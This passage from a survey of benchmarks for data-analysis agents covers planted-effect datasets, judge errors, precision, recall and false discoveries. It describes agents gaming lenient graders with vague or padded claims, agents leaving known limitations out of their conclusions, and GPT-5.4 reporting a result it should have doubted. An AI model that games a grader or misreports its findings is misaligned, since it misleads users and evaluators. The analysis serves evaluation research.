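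Zhu and colleagues also object that InsightBench relies on a single judge, ignores wrong insights and gives no credit for correct ones missing from the answer key. Their replacement has 100 datasets with ten insights each, which language models helped to write and people checked. It keeps InsightBench's formula as a measure of recall. It also measures precision, by scoring each of the *agent's* insights on its highest similarity to any planted one and averaging the scores. An F1 score combines recall and precision.

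The choice of similarity measure can change which agent scores best. Pandas Agent with GPT-4o had the best F1 score on InsightEval when similarity was measured by ROUGE-1. Agent Poirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked well below Pandas Agent on that measure, but had the best F1 score by the average of two language-model judges.

### Effects planted in text

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plants effects in written descriptions instead of tables. Its generator gives each case a set of hidden yes/no features, such as whether a voter opposes corporate tax cuts, and computes the outcome from them with a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a small decision tree. A language model then turns the features into text, such as a tweet. The agent sees only the texts and outcomes, so it has to work out what the features are before it can relate them to the outcomes.

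There are five synthetic tasks, which account for 184 of the benchmark's 194 datasets. Agents have to explain how people vote or what their personal preferences are from their tweets, who gets into college, which shoes customers buy, and how much sunlight a marine ecosystem receives. In the simplest college dataset, students with an A in maths get in and everyone else is rejected. Liu and colleagues make this harder in several ways:

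- They flip 10% of the admission decisions at random.
- They add other routes to admission, such as having more than two strong activities.
- They require a combination, such as an A in maths and at least one publication.
- They add irrelevant facts about the students.

In the voting and personality tasks, a feature can also be hidden in the wording. For example, a tweet might hint at support for the Democrats through a comment on a court ruling.

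HypoBench measures success on these tasks by the hypothesis discovery rate. According to the project's *Evaluation Methods* web page, this rate covers both finding the relevant features and correctly describing how they relate to the outcome. If four features matter, and an agent names three of them and gets the relationship right for two of those three, multiplying the two parts would give 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. The best rate was 93.8% on the simplest datasets and 38.8% on the hardest.

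Liu and colleagues' main measure scores hypotheses by their predictions instead of by matching sentences. They give the agent's hypotheses to a language model, ask it to predict the outcomes of new cases and count how many it gets right. The catch-all report would do badly because it gives no basis for a prediction. But a hypothesis based on a decoy variable can do well. In the hospital example, a rule that patients who see the specialist stay longer than a week and others don't would be right for about 80% of patients, even though seeing the specialist has no effect on length of stay. The predicting model can also fill gaps in a hypothesis from its own knowledge. It could probably classify many tweets correctly even if given only the hypothesis that political opinions affect votes.

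### How judge errors change a score

A judge can make two kinds of error, missing a correct report or matching a planted effect that the agent didn't find. Let *R* be the true recall, *m* the share of correct reports that the judge misses, and *f* the share of unfound effects that it wrongly counts as found. The measured recall is

*R*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *R*)*f*

With a true recall of 0.40, a miss rate of 10% and a false-match rate of 5%, the measured recall is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39. This is close to the true value only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

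| True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |

The same judge makes weak agents look better and strong ones look worse. If the author knows both error rates, solving for *R* undoes the distortion:

*R* = (measured recall − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40.

The correction is harder when the judge's error rates differ between agents. If the judge misses 20% of the correct reports from an agent with a terse style, that agent's measured recall would be 0.35, four points below that of an equally good agent whose style the judge handles better. The author would need the judge's error rates for each agent separately.

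To estimate the miss rate, people have to grade a sample of reports. The author can estimate the false-match rate with less work by grading reports against the wrong answer key, for example one from another dataset with the same columns but different planted effects. Any match is then false, unless the datasets happen to share an effect. Sahu and colleagues ran a similar test. They varied the slope of a planted rise in the time taken to resolve incidents, and included versions in which the time fell. No agent got credit for reporting a rise in those versions. This is encouraging, but it covers only one effect in one dataset.

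Evidence on how well language-model judges agree with people is limited. Zhu and colleagues had ten experts score a sample of 30 items and found that F1 came closer to the experts' scores than recall did. But F1 was also higher than recall for every agent, so it may have been closer only because the experts scored more generously than the language models. These averages don't show whether the judge and the experts agreed on individual insights.

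A second comparison in the same paper has this problem. The language model o3-mini and human experts both checked the benchmark's questions for factual errors. The model passed 90.5% of them and the experts 93.5%. With those totals, they could have disagreed on 3% to 16% of the questions.

### Vague claims and long lists

An agent can exploit a lenient grader by claiming very little. When a DiscoveryBench question leaves out only the relationship, the agent could repeat the context and variables from the question, add that "there is a relationship" and score up to 50 without opening the data file. By comparison, the best agent in the 2024 paper averaged about 25 on the real tasks.

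The simplest remedy is to require a direction and a size, as OpenHypBench does. For free-form reports, an author could grade each claim a second time against a reversed answer key, in which discounts lower sales in large shops. The accurate report fits only the real key, while the no-direction and catch-all reports fit both keys equally well and so should get no credit.

InsightBench scores each planted insight by its best match among the agent's insights, so reporting extra insights can raise the score but never lower it. Agent Poirot, which Sahu and colleagues built, produces 15 insights per dataset, while the answer key has fewer than five on average.

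A longer list of claims also gives the judge more chances to make a false match. Suppose the 5% false-match rate applies to each claim separately and an agent makes ten claims. An effect that the agent didn't find then has a 40% chance of being matched to at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a true recall of 0.40 and the same 10% miss rate, measured recall would be about 0.62.

Precision penalizes long lists. In DiscoveryBench, the penalty comes from wrong contexts. If an agent adds nine claims with wrong contexts to one perfect claim, its precision is 0.1, its recall is 1, and its score falls from 100 to 18. InsightEval's precision is easier to inflate, because an agent can repeat its best insight. An agent with one insight at a similarity of 0.9 and another at 0.3 has a precision of 0.6. If it includes nine reworded versions of the better insight instead of one, its precision rises to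 0.84.

OpenHypBench prevents this by removing duplicates, which also stops agents from guessing an effect's size by trial and error. With a 10% tolerance, twelve guesses would cover every size from 1 to 10 sales a day. The evaluator keeps only the first version of a claim, whether or not it is true, so the other eleven would not count. However, an agent that corrects itself later in its list is still scored on its first figure. A benchmark could avoid this by letting agents revise their list before they submit it.

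The rule may not cover guesses at a threshold. In the paper's example, the cut-off of 47 days is part of the claim's form, so claims with cut-offs of 45 and 50 days could count as separate. Each wrong claim would still lower the agent's precision.

*Searching for What Matters* also compares methods at equal list lengths, by randomly drawing the same number of claims from each method's output, up to 25 per table. One method, which gave the language model a ranking of the columns by how well they predicted the outcome, had a recall of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the model without code. With equal numbers of claims, the two methods performed similarly, and the paper concludes that the ranking helped mainly by leading the model to propose more claims.

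## How many planted effects agents recover

Agents now find most planted faults in a table but miss many planted relationships. Jia and colleagues asked six models 140 questions each about the SleuthBench tables, 76 on data quality and 64 on how features contribute to the target. The agents had a Python tool, and only fully correct answers counted. Accuracy was 83.8% on data quality, 41.9% on feature contributions, and 64.6% overall. The last column shows the results of a second round, in which the agents could also consult precomputed statistics.

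| Model | Data quality | Feature contributions | Feature contributions, with precomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All models | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

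With Python alone, the best and worst models are 9 points apart on data quality and 53 points apart on feature contributions. A score near 50% on 64 questions has a standard error of about six points, so Terra's lead over Fable 5 could be due to chance, but Sol's lead over both probably isn't.

Some of the data-quality points are easy to earn. In the template about a very rare group, the right answer is apparently always "not enough evidence", so an agent that gave this answer regardless of the data would score full marks.

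### Business language

Wording questions in business language lowered overall accuracy from 67.1% to 62.1%. The loss came entirely from questions about feature contributions, where accuracy fell from 51.0% to 32.8%. On data quality, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.8%. Some of the data-quality questions contain more hints in their business versions. For example, when the task is to find a column that marks corrupted rows, the business version mentions a yes-or-no column in which someone has already marked records for review. In the statistical version, the agent must give a rule that would exclude problematic rows and work out that such a column exists.

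GPT-5.6 Sol answered 61 of the 70 business questions correctly, compared with 51 of the 70 statistical ones. The other five models together did worse on the business questions, with 57% correct compared with 66% on the statistical ones.

Most of the drop on feature contributions probably came from agents failing to identify which analysis to run. When they could consult the precomputed statistics, the gap between the two wordings shrank from 18 points to 6, although the questions were no clearer. Unclear questions could still explain part of the drop, since three templates use the same vague business question about pairs that behave unexpectedly.

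### What precomputed statistics change

Jia and colleagues call these statistics the Empirical Layer. It contains column summaries, correlations, missing-value patterns, outlier reports and the results of an explainable boosting machine, which predicts the target by adding up one curve per feature and one surface per pair of features. An agent can look at each curve and surface separately, so an inverted U shows up as a hump in one curve, and an XOR effect as a chequered surface.

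A program computes the layer from the edited table and the name of the target column, so it adds no information that the agents lacked, and they could have run similar analyses in Python. With the layer, the number of correct answers on feature contributions rose from 161 to 261 out of 384, while the number on data quality rose by one. Without it, the agents had missed evidence in the table because they looked in the wrong place or used the wrong method. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the least from the layer, having found the most without it.

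The size of the gain may be specific to this benchmark. An explainable boosting machine breaks the data down into effects of single features and pairs, which are the effects SleuthBench plants. (Rich Caruana, one of the benchmark's creators, also helped develop this kind of model.) A planted ratio of two columns, or an effect that needs three columns, would be harder to spot in its output.

The layer also changed the kind of mistake agents made. Completely wrong answers on feature contributions fell from 192 to 84, while partly correct ones rose from 31 to 39. A partly correct answer might name the right column but give the wrong value, or name only one column of a pair.

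### Recall on OpenHypBench

Unlike SleuthBench, OpenHypBench doesn't specify what kind of effect the agent should look for. *Searching for What Matters* compares nine methods on the benchmark's 351 planted effects. The six that use a language model all use Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the Claude Sonnet 5 in the table above.

| Method | How it works | Recall | Minutes per table |
|---|---|---|---|
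| PC | Tests which columns stay related to the outcome after adjusting for others | 0.00 | 8 |
| Correlation mining | Ranks columns by correlation with the outcome | 0.01 | 1 |
| Subgroup analysis | Looks for groups with unusual outcomes | 0.05 | 3 |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and code | 0.16 | 33 |
| Model without code | Reads summaries and 1,000 rows | 0.33 | 12 |
| AutoDiscovery | Proposes and tests surprising findings | 0.38 | 41 |
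| Claude Code | Writes and runs any analysis | 0.39 | 55 |
| XGBoost+LLM | Like the model without code, plus a ranking of columns | 0.40 | 13 |
| HypAgent | Described below | 0.51 | 45 |

The near-zero scores of the three statistical methods are weak evidence about whether they found the right columns. PC, for example, returns a list of columns linked to the outcome, but the evaluator requires a direction, a size and any condition. A person could still use such a list as a starting point.

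AutoDiscovery looks for results that differ from what the language model would predict. That may be a handicap on this benchmark, because the prompt used to create the effects specified plausible ones.

Recall also depends on the kind of effect. The stronger methods recovered between 58% and 84% of effects that come from a combination of columns, such as a ratio. All methods did badly on simple thresholds, on effects confined to one group and on Simpson's reversals like the one in the hospital example. Results varied more between methods for effects that change direction. HypAgent had the highest recall in five of the seven families. XGBoost+LLM did best on U-shaped effects, and the model without code did best on thresholds.

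Surprisingly, agents find ratios more easily than thresholds, probably partly because useful ratios are often familiar. Anyone who has worked with loans would try dividing debt by income, and so would a language model. But a model couldn't tell from general knowledge that customers start to leave after 47 days rather than 30. A wrong cut-off also distorts the effect size. In the example of the 1,000 shops, moving the cut-off from 10% to 15% shrank the apparent gap from 3 sales to 2. With a 10% tolerance for effect size, that claim would fail even if the grader accepted the wrong cut-off.

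### How HypAgent searches

HypAgent repeats three stages until it runs out of promising leads.

1. **Remove explained variation.** It fits a regression to the effects it has already accepted and subtracts the prediction from the outcome.
2. **Triage.** The language model proposes six directions to look in. A program scores each on 1,000 rows and passes on the best.
3. **Refine.** The language model gets up to ten turns of code on the full table to turn that direction into a precise claim.

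The first stage keeps the search from returning to the same strong effect. Suppose 56% of customers leave if they haven't bought anything for 47 days, and 50% of the others do. After subtracting each group's rate, a customer from the first group counts as 0.44 if they left and −0.56 if they stayed, and one from the second group counts as 0.5 or −0.5. Both groups then average zero, so the time since the last purchase no longer seems to matter and weaker effects become easier to see. HypAgent divides each numerical variable into five equal bins for this step, so a small part of an effect remains if its cut-off falls in the middle of a bin.

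The triage score is the share of the remaining variation that lies between groups of rows, with numerical variables again split into five groups. HypAgent drops any direction that scores below 0.02, which is a high threshold for weak effects. If half of all customers leave and a planted effect makes the leaving rate differ by six percentage points between two equal halves of the table, the true score is 0.06², or 0.0036. The difference would have to be about 14 points to reach 0.02. HypAgent stopped after 20 to 36 attempts per table, although its budget allowed 50, because none of its six new directions passed. A lower threshold on a larger sample might have kept the search going, but HypAgent would also have followed up more dead ends.

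In the third stage, the language model looks for ranges, groups and other variables that change the effect. A program then adjusts for the 12 columns most strongly correlated with the proposed cause. HypAgent accepts the claim only if the adjusted effect keeps the same direction and is still larger than two percentage points between the low and high ends of the variable's range. This check should ideally remove decoy variables, but it can fail if the shared cause isn't among the 12 columns.

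The researchers removed each stage in turn to measure its contribution. Removing triage lowered recall from 0.51 to 0.38, and removing the subtraction lowered it about as much. Without refinement, recall fell to 0.15, less than half that of the model that couldn't run code. Even a good search for directions therefore recovers few effects unless refinement turns those directions into exact claims.

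### Where the missed effects were lost

HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 planted effects. In 53 cases it never found a relevant variable, in 87 it found one but described the wrong form, and in 32 it had the form right but the size wrong. It therefore found a relevant variable for 298 effects, also got the form right for 211, and got the size right as well for 179.

| Step | Effects remaining | Share of all planted effects |
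|---|---|---|
| Planted | 351 | 100% |
| Found a relevant variable | 298 | 85% |
| Also described the form correctly | 211 | 60% |
| Also gave the right size | 179 | 51% |

Finding a variable was the easiest step, but the 85% overstates the agent's skill. Each table has about 60 columns and 23 planted effects, many of which involve two or more columns. An agent that named 26 columns at random, about one per HypAgent attempt, would name at least one column from a given two-column effect 68% of the time.

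The SleuthBench results seem to show the opposite. With Python alone, agents failed on 223 feature-contribution questions, and in 192 of those they got no part of the answer right. Usually they had not found the right column. However, the two benchmarks involve different tasks. SleuthBench's agents often know the shape and have to find the one column that has it. Finding a column that matters is not enough, and most columns in a table of bike rentals matter. HypAgent can start from any column that matters and then has to work out the shape.

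In both cases, the hard part is matching each variable to the form of its effect. An agent can rank 12 columns by importance with one line of code, but it has to check the shape of each column's or pair's effect to find which column has a plateau or which pair has an XOR effect. Fitted curves and surfaces show these shapes directly, which would explain why they helped so much in SleuthBench.

### Rows, features and the number of effects

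*Searching for What Matters* also varies the size of the problem, changing one number at a time from a standard setting of one million rows, 50 features and 20 planted effects. HypAgent's F1 scores are below.

| What changes | From | To | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.44 → 0.61 |
| Features | 50 | 100 | 0.61 → 0.45 |
| Planted effects | 5 | 50 | 0.47 → about 0.63 |

Doubling the number of features lowered the score by about as much as a thousandfold increase in rows raised it. The score with 50 features was measured at the standard setting of one million rows and equals the score with 10 million, so the last tenfold increase in rows seems not to have improved the score.

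More rows make each test more reliable but don't help the agent choose which test to run. A table with 50 features has 1,225 pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. HypAgent makes about 26 attempts per table and considers six directions before each, so it considers fewer than 160 directions in total, which is a much smaller share of the possibilities when the table is wide. The statistical effect of testing more pairs is small by comparison, since the number of rows needed grows slowly with the number of tests.

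The same reasoning explains why more planted effects made the task easier. When only five effects are hidden among 50 features, most analyses an agent could try will find nothing, whereas with 50 effects almost any reasonable analysis will find one, and a claim is also more likely to be true. A benchmark with many effects per table may therefore make an agent look better than it would on a table with only a few.

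In the supply-chain simulation by Łabędzki and colleagues, the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when the low-quality batches left weaker traces. Adding redundant summary tables or making the prompt clearer changed the average by less than 0.02.

### Running the same analysis again

An average hides how much an agent's answers vary when it repeats the same task. Łabędzki and colleagues ran 15 configurations of eight model families five times in each of four versions of the supply-chain task, for 300 runs in all. They measured instability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. They then combined the two into a "Business utility":

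utility = average score × exp(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

where CV is the coefficient of variation. The table gives the averages over the four versions for some of the configurations.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average score | CV | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
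| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.002 |

A CV of 2 is the highest possible with five runs, and it occurs only when one run scores above zero and the other four score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro on low effort must therefore have had only one successful run in each of the four versions of the task. Those runs averaged about 0.5, so anyone who saw only one of them would greatly overestimate the model.

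More reasoning made GPT-5.4 better and steadier, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse and less steady. With only five runs per version, some of these differences could be chance. The utility formula is also somewhat arbitrary, and the raw CV is easier to interpret. The formula's two constants come from psychological research on how people weigh losses of money, and a manager has no particular reason to discount an unreliable analyst by the same amount.

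Newer models are not always steadier either. On a later set of ten synthetic tasks from the same company, scored with the same formula, Claude Fable 5 had the highest average of eight models, at 0.50, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.48. After the discount for instability, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 0.46 and Claude Fable 5 second with 0.42.

Agents are also inconsistent on real files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test in which 26 models made five attempts at each of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents. The best model, Claude Opus 5, was right on all five attempts for 54% of the questions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 88%, so testing each question only once could make the model look much more reliable than it is.

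### DiscoveryBench from 2024 to 2026

DiscoveryBench has the longest record of scores, though most of the later ones are for real data. In 2024, the best agent averaged about 25 out of 100 on the real tasks. A year later, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 34 on the data-analysis part of a larger suite. That part consists of 264 DiscoveryBench tasks, which is also the number of real tasks in DiscoveryBench, so it apparently contains no planted effects.

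The Allen Institute for AI, which owns the suite, tested newer models in April 2026. According to its *AstaBench update* (2026), GPT-5.5 did best of these models on data analysis, but top scores in that category had risen only moderately, while top scores for writing and running code had risen substantially.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, trained a small model for this kind of work and raised its DiscoveryBench score from 20.0 to 35.2, slightly above the 34.7 of the much larger Intern-S1-Pro. Each training task has a hidden graph of the steps that a sound analysis needs, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking it. The model earns a reward whenever a turn completes a new step, so it learns from good intermediate work as well as from the final answer. Training helped less on a set of business questions,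 where accuracy rose from 12.4% to 17.8%.

These scores come from different judges, so a rise of one or two points isn't evidence that agents improved. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini as the judge and measured 13.2 for GPT-4o, which had averaged 15.4 on the real tasks in 2024. This suggests their judge doesn't give higher scores than the original one, although the agents' instructions also differed.

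The score multiplies the grades for context, variables and relationship, so an agent that got 0.7 on each would score 0.7³, or 34 out of 100. An agent that got full marks on a third of the tasks and zero on the rest would average about the same, and the published averages don't distinguish the two. A score of 35 therefore doesn't mean that the agent got 35% of the findings right.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

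*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on real biological data. Neither SleuthBench nor OpenHypBench has results for GPT-6 Astra. The *DISCERN* benchmark has 79 tasks on data integrity and 102 on analysis, with planted problems in some tasks and clean data in others. In another 22 tasks, the agent must propose a hypothesis from evidence it receives.

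GPT-6 Astra scored highest on data integrity (86.1 out of 100), and Claude Opus 5 scored highest on analysis (81.7). These scores include partial credit. Across all eight models, 60.8% of answers on data integrity were perfect, compared with 34.2% on analysis. SleuthBench shows a similar gap, though its tasks and grading are different. Only 0.6% of hypotheses earned full marks, but this doesn't measure recall, because the grade also covers novelty and how the agent responds to criticism.

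One analysis task concerns a chemical mark that covers long stretches of DNA. The standard software looks for narrow peaks unless the user changes a setting. With the default, it runs without an error and returns a list that looks complete, but it breaks the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much DNA carries the mark. An agent can therefore detect the mark but misreport its extent. Huang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes recognized such a limitation during the analysis but left it out of their conclusions.

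## Reported effects that were never planted

An agent's report usually contains findings that match nothing in the answer key. In the hospital example, suppose the answer key lists only one effect, that the drug shortens stays by two days. The table also has columns for the patient's age and day of admission, which the generator fills at random. The agent could then make at least five kinds of unplanted claim.

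| Origin | Example | True of the generator? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental effect | Severe illness lengthens stays | Yes |
| Chance pattern | Patients admitted on a Tuesday leave 0.8 days earlier | No |
| Decoy or confounding | Seeing a specialist adds 4.2 days | No |
| Prior knowledge | Older patients stay longer | Not here, though it could be in another table |
| Planted effect described wrongly | The drug shortens stays, but only for severely ill patients | Partly |

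A grader that accepts only matches with the answer key treats all five as errors. This unfairly penalises the agent that noticed severity, the strongest influence on length of stay in the table. It also hides differences that matter to a developer. An agent that invents effects of age needs to look at the data more, while one that gets the drug's scope wrong needs to analyse it better.

### True findings in an edited table

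Scoring precision against the answer key is most unfair when the effects were planted in a real table, because the key omits all of the table's original relationships. Suppose an agent reports ten findings about bike rentals, one of which is the planted inverted U. Its precision against the answer key is 0.1. If seven of the other nine findings describe real effects, such as those of the hour or the weather, its true precision is 0.8.

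Someone grading open-ended reports on SleuthBench's tables could still check some of the unplanted findings. If a pattern also appears in the unedited copy, the edit did not create it. The grader could then test the pattern on unused rows to see whether it was a fluke. Jia and colleagues use 1,000 of the 17,379 rows in the bike dataset, which leaves more than 16,000 for this test. Neither check can rule out confounding, since a confounded association is just as strong in the unused rows.

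### Testing any claim on the hidden model

An author who generated the whole table can settle the causal question as well. For each claim, the evaluator in *Searching for What Matters* computes a contrast on OpenHypBench's hidden causal model:

τ = E[*Y* | do(*T* = *t*₁), *c*] − E[*Y* | do(*T* = *t*₀), *c*]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *T* is the variable that supposedly affects it, *t*₁ and *t*₀ are the two values of *T* to compare, *c* is the group the claim applies to, E is an average, and "do" stands for an intervention. A claim about a U-shape or a reversal requires comparing more than two settings.

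The specialist visit is a decoy. Among the 1,000 patients, those who saw a specialist stayed 4.2 days longer than those who didn't. To test whether the visits caused the longer stays, the evaluator sends every patient to a specialist, then none, while keeping severity and the drug unchanged.

| | With specialist | Without specialist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, as recorded | 9.1 days | 4.9 days | 4.2 |
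| Severe patients, as recorded | 10.5 days | 10.5 days | 0 |
| Mild patients, as recorded | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 0 |
| All patients, after the intervention | 7 days | 7 days | 0 |

The equation for length of stay does not include the specialist, so the intervention has no effect on length of stay and the claim is false. An agent could have discovered this from the table alone by comparing patients of equal severity, as the two middle rows show.

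An incidental effect passes the same test, but only if the agent and the evaluator use the same definition of "effect". Making every patient severely ill gives an average stay of 10.5 days, and making every patient mildly ill gives 3.5, so severity adds 7 days. The equation for length of stay adds 8 days for severity, but severe patients get the drug more often, which shortens their stays. An agent that holds the drug constant will correctly estimate 8 days, but an evaluator that lets the drug vary and allows a 10% error will reject that estimate as 14% too high.

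OpenHypBench uses 60,000 pairs of simulated cases for each claim, and the pairing reduces sampling error. Suppose an intervention raises the share of customers who leave from 50% to 52%. With two separate groups of 60,000, the measured difference would have a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. The 10% rule allows an error of only 0.2 points, so even an exactly correct claim would fail about half the time. If both cases in a pair share the same random draws, and the intervention never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left, only 2% of the pairs have different outcomes. The standard error then falls to about 0.06 points, and an accurate claim almost always passes.

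A claim that passes this test but matches no planted effect counts towards precision but not recall. This credit seems to have made little difference to HypAgent's precision. HypAgent made about 395 attempts over the 15 tables, and each attempt yields at most one claim. If the reported precision of 0.47 covers all tables together, fewer than 190 of its claims can have been true. It recovered 179 planted effects, so at most about ten of its true claims described effects that were not planted. The credit would matter far more on an edited real table, where the author has no causal model to intervene on.

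### Precision on OpenHypBench

More than half of HypAgent's claims failed the intervention test, though it did better than all the other methods. Claude Code had a precision of 0.31, AutoDiscovery 0.21 and the model without code 0.18. The last figure indicates how well a model can do on these tables from prior knowledge alone. Four out of five plausible claims from the model without code were false or inaccurate, even though a related model had chosen the planted effects for their plausibility.

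Precision and recall together give a rough minimum for the number of failed claims. Claude Code recovered an average of nine of the roughly 23 effects planted in each table, so at a precision of 0.31 it must have made at least 29 claims per table, at least 20 of which failed. The same calculation for HypAgent gives a minimum of about 25 claims and 13 failures per table. The model without code had at least 35 failures per table. Acting on every claim from any of the three would waste a lot of effort.

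Not all the failed claims were invented, since a claim also fails if its effect size is more than 10% off. HypAgent missed 119 planted effects after finding a relevant variable. If each miss led to one wrong claim in its report, these would account for more than half of its roughly 200 failed claims. *Searching for What Matters* gives causes for the missed effects but not for the failed claims, so the true share could be smaller.

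Removing HypAgent's refinement stage, which turns a lead into a precise claim, increased unsupported claims by 58.5% and lowered precision from 0.47 to 0.16. Precision was 0.32 without the step that subtracts effects already found, and 0.39 without triage. HypAgent's precision therefore depends mainly on how it handles leads after finding them.

### Sixty features and 1,770 pairs

Chance patterns become a problem when an agent searches widely. A table with 60 features has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs of features. Suppose 20 of those pairs have a real interaction, and the agent tests all 1,770 at the 5% level with 80% power. On average, it will find 16 real interactions and about 88 false ones, since 5% of the other 1,750 pairs reach significance by chance. Its precision is then 16/104, or about 15%, even though it ran every test correctly.

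The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each pair to 0.05/1,770, or about 0.00003. This keeps the chance of any false findings below 5%. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the Bonferroni threshold, the second smallest with twice that threshold, and so on. The agent then reports every result up to the last one that passes.

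| Rule | Real pairs found | False pairs found | Real, with four times the rows | False, with four times the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each pair | 16 | 88 | 20 | 88 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 2–3 | Under 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 1–2 | Under 1 | 18 | Under 1 |

With the original number of rows, both corrections remove nearly all the false findings and most of the real ones. With four times as many rows, they remove almost none of the real ones. More rows do not reduce the false findings of an agent that skips the correction, because 5% of the pairs with no planted effect will still reach significance at any table size.

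An agent can also improve its precision by choosing better pairs to test. If *r* is the share of tested pairs that are real, then

precision = (*r* × power) / (*r* × power + (1 − *r*) × threshold)

In the example, *r* is 1.1%. If the agent's general knowledge let it narrow the list to 100 pairs that included all 20 real ones, it would find 16 real and 4 false interactions without any correction, for a precision of 80%. Prior knowledge is useful in this way as long as the agent still tests what it proposes. For example, DiscoPER's language model kept proposing textbook ecology for the edited wildlife records, and the testing code rejected it.

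An agent often makes more comparisons than there are tests in its code. If it plots a dozen pairs of variables and tests only the one that stands out, it has in effect made a dozen comparisons.

### A pair with 336 combinations

Some measures can also favour chance patterns. In the SleuthBench traffic case, GPT-5.6 Luna chose weather description and month instead of the planted pair. Those two variables had 336 possible combinations, and the dataset had only 1,000 rows.

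If the outcome is pure noise and the 1,000 rows are sorted into *k* groups, differences between the group averages will account for (*k* − 1)/999 of the variation on average. That is 0.3% for the four groups of a median split and 34% for 336 groups. Some kinds of weather never occur in some months, but even 150 combinations would account for 15%. A planted effect that explained a tenth of the variation could therefore rank below a pair of variables with no effect.

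Mutual information, one of the measures Luna compared, has the same bias unless the analyst corrects for it. A simple correction is to shuffle the outcome a few hundred times, recompute the measure each time, and see how far the real value exceeds the shuffled ones. But chance may not explain Luna's choice. The traffic table is real, so weather and month might actually interact, and the answer key can't be used to tell whether Luna reported an incidental effect or a chance pattern.

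### False findings in shuffled data

Shuffling also shows what an agent reports when there is nothing to find. Rewolinski and colleagues took 11 real datasets, each with a yes/no research question, and shuffled every column separately so that any relationship in the shuffled copy was accidental. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the original and the shuffled version of each dataset 100 times, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs differed in details that should not matter, such as irrelevant extra columns or a sentence in the prompt that favoured one answer.

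On the shuffled data, the agent's average answer was between 7 and 32, depending on the dataset, so it usually recognized that there was no effect. Most of the exceptions came from two mistakes, one of which was misreading the p-value. For example, when asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, described them as evidence for a reduction and answered 80.

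The other mistake was picking the most favourable test. One question was whether age, sex and help from others influence how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts. In a shuffled copy, the agent found p-values of 0.31 for age, 0.14 for help and 0.012 for sex, and answered 60, a "weak yes". Three independent tests will produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance 14% of the time. The agent had reported all three results, so a reader could have spotted the problem, but not from the final answer alone.

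Rewolinski and colleagues use this comparison to check a positive conclusion in two ways. The average answer on the real data must be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data must overlap by less than 20%. Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. A sixth, on class sizes in Californian schools, passed only the first. Its average answer was 56 on the real data and 17 on the shuffled data, but the answers on the real data varied so much that the overlap was 28%.

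According to the paper, a positive conclusion is not well supported in 6 of the 11 datasets, although a single run might give one. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was already no, so the danger there is that a user who runs the agent once will happen to get a yes.

Another experiment used data in which the features explained only 1% of the variation in the outcome. For two of the datasets, on red cards in soccer and on mortgage approvals, the agent still answered yes on average. Large datasets can make such a small effect statistically significant, so the agent was not reporting noise. But the user can't tell from a yes/no answer that the effect is tiny.

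Neither check protects against decoys. Shuffling also breaks the link between the specialist and length of stay, so an agent that wrongly blamed the specialist would pass both checks by answering yes on the real table and no on the shuffled one.

A fully shuffled table is the limiting case of a planted dataset, with no effects to recover. Recall is therefore undefined, and a single reported effect makes precision 0. An evaluator can only count how often the agent reports an effect when it should report none.

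### P-Bench and Fisher-R1

An agent can also report a false finding by applying the wrong test to a sound question. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research about whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity (the share of the sample that is cancer cells). A few extreme tumours make a linear regression highly significant, but a rank-based test, which extreme values barely affect, shows no association. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers, ran the linear regression anyway and reported an association.

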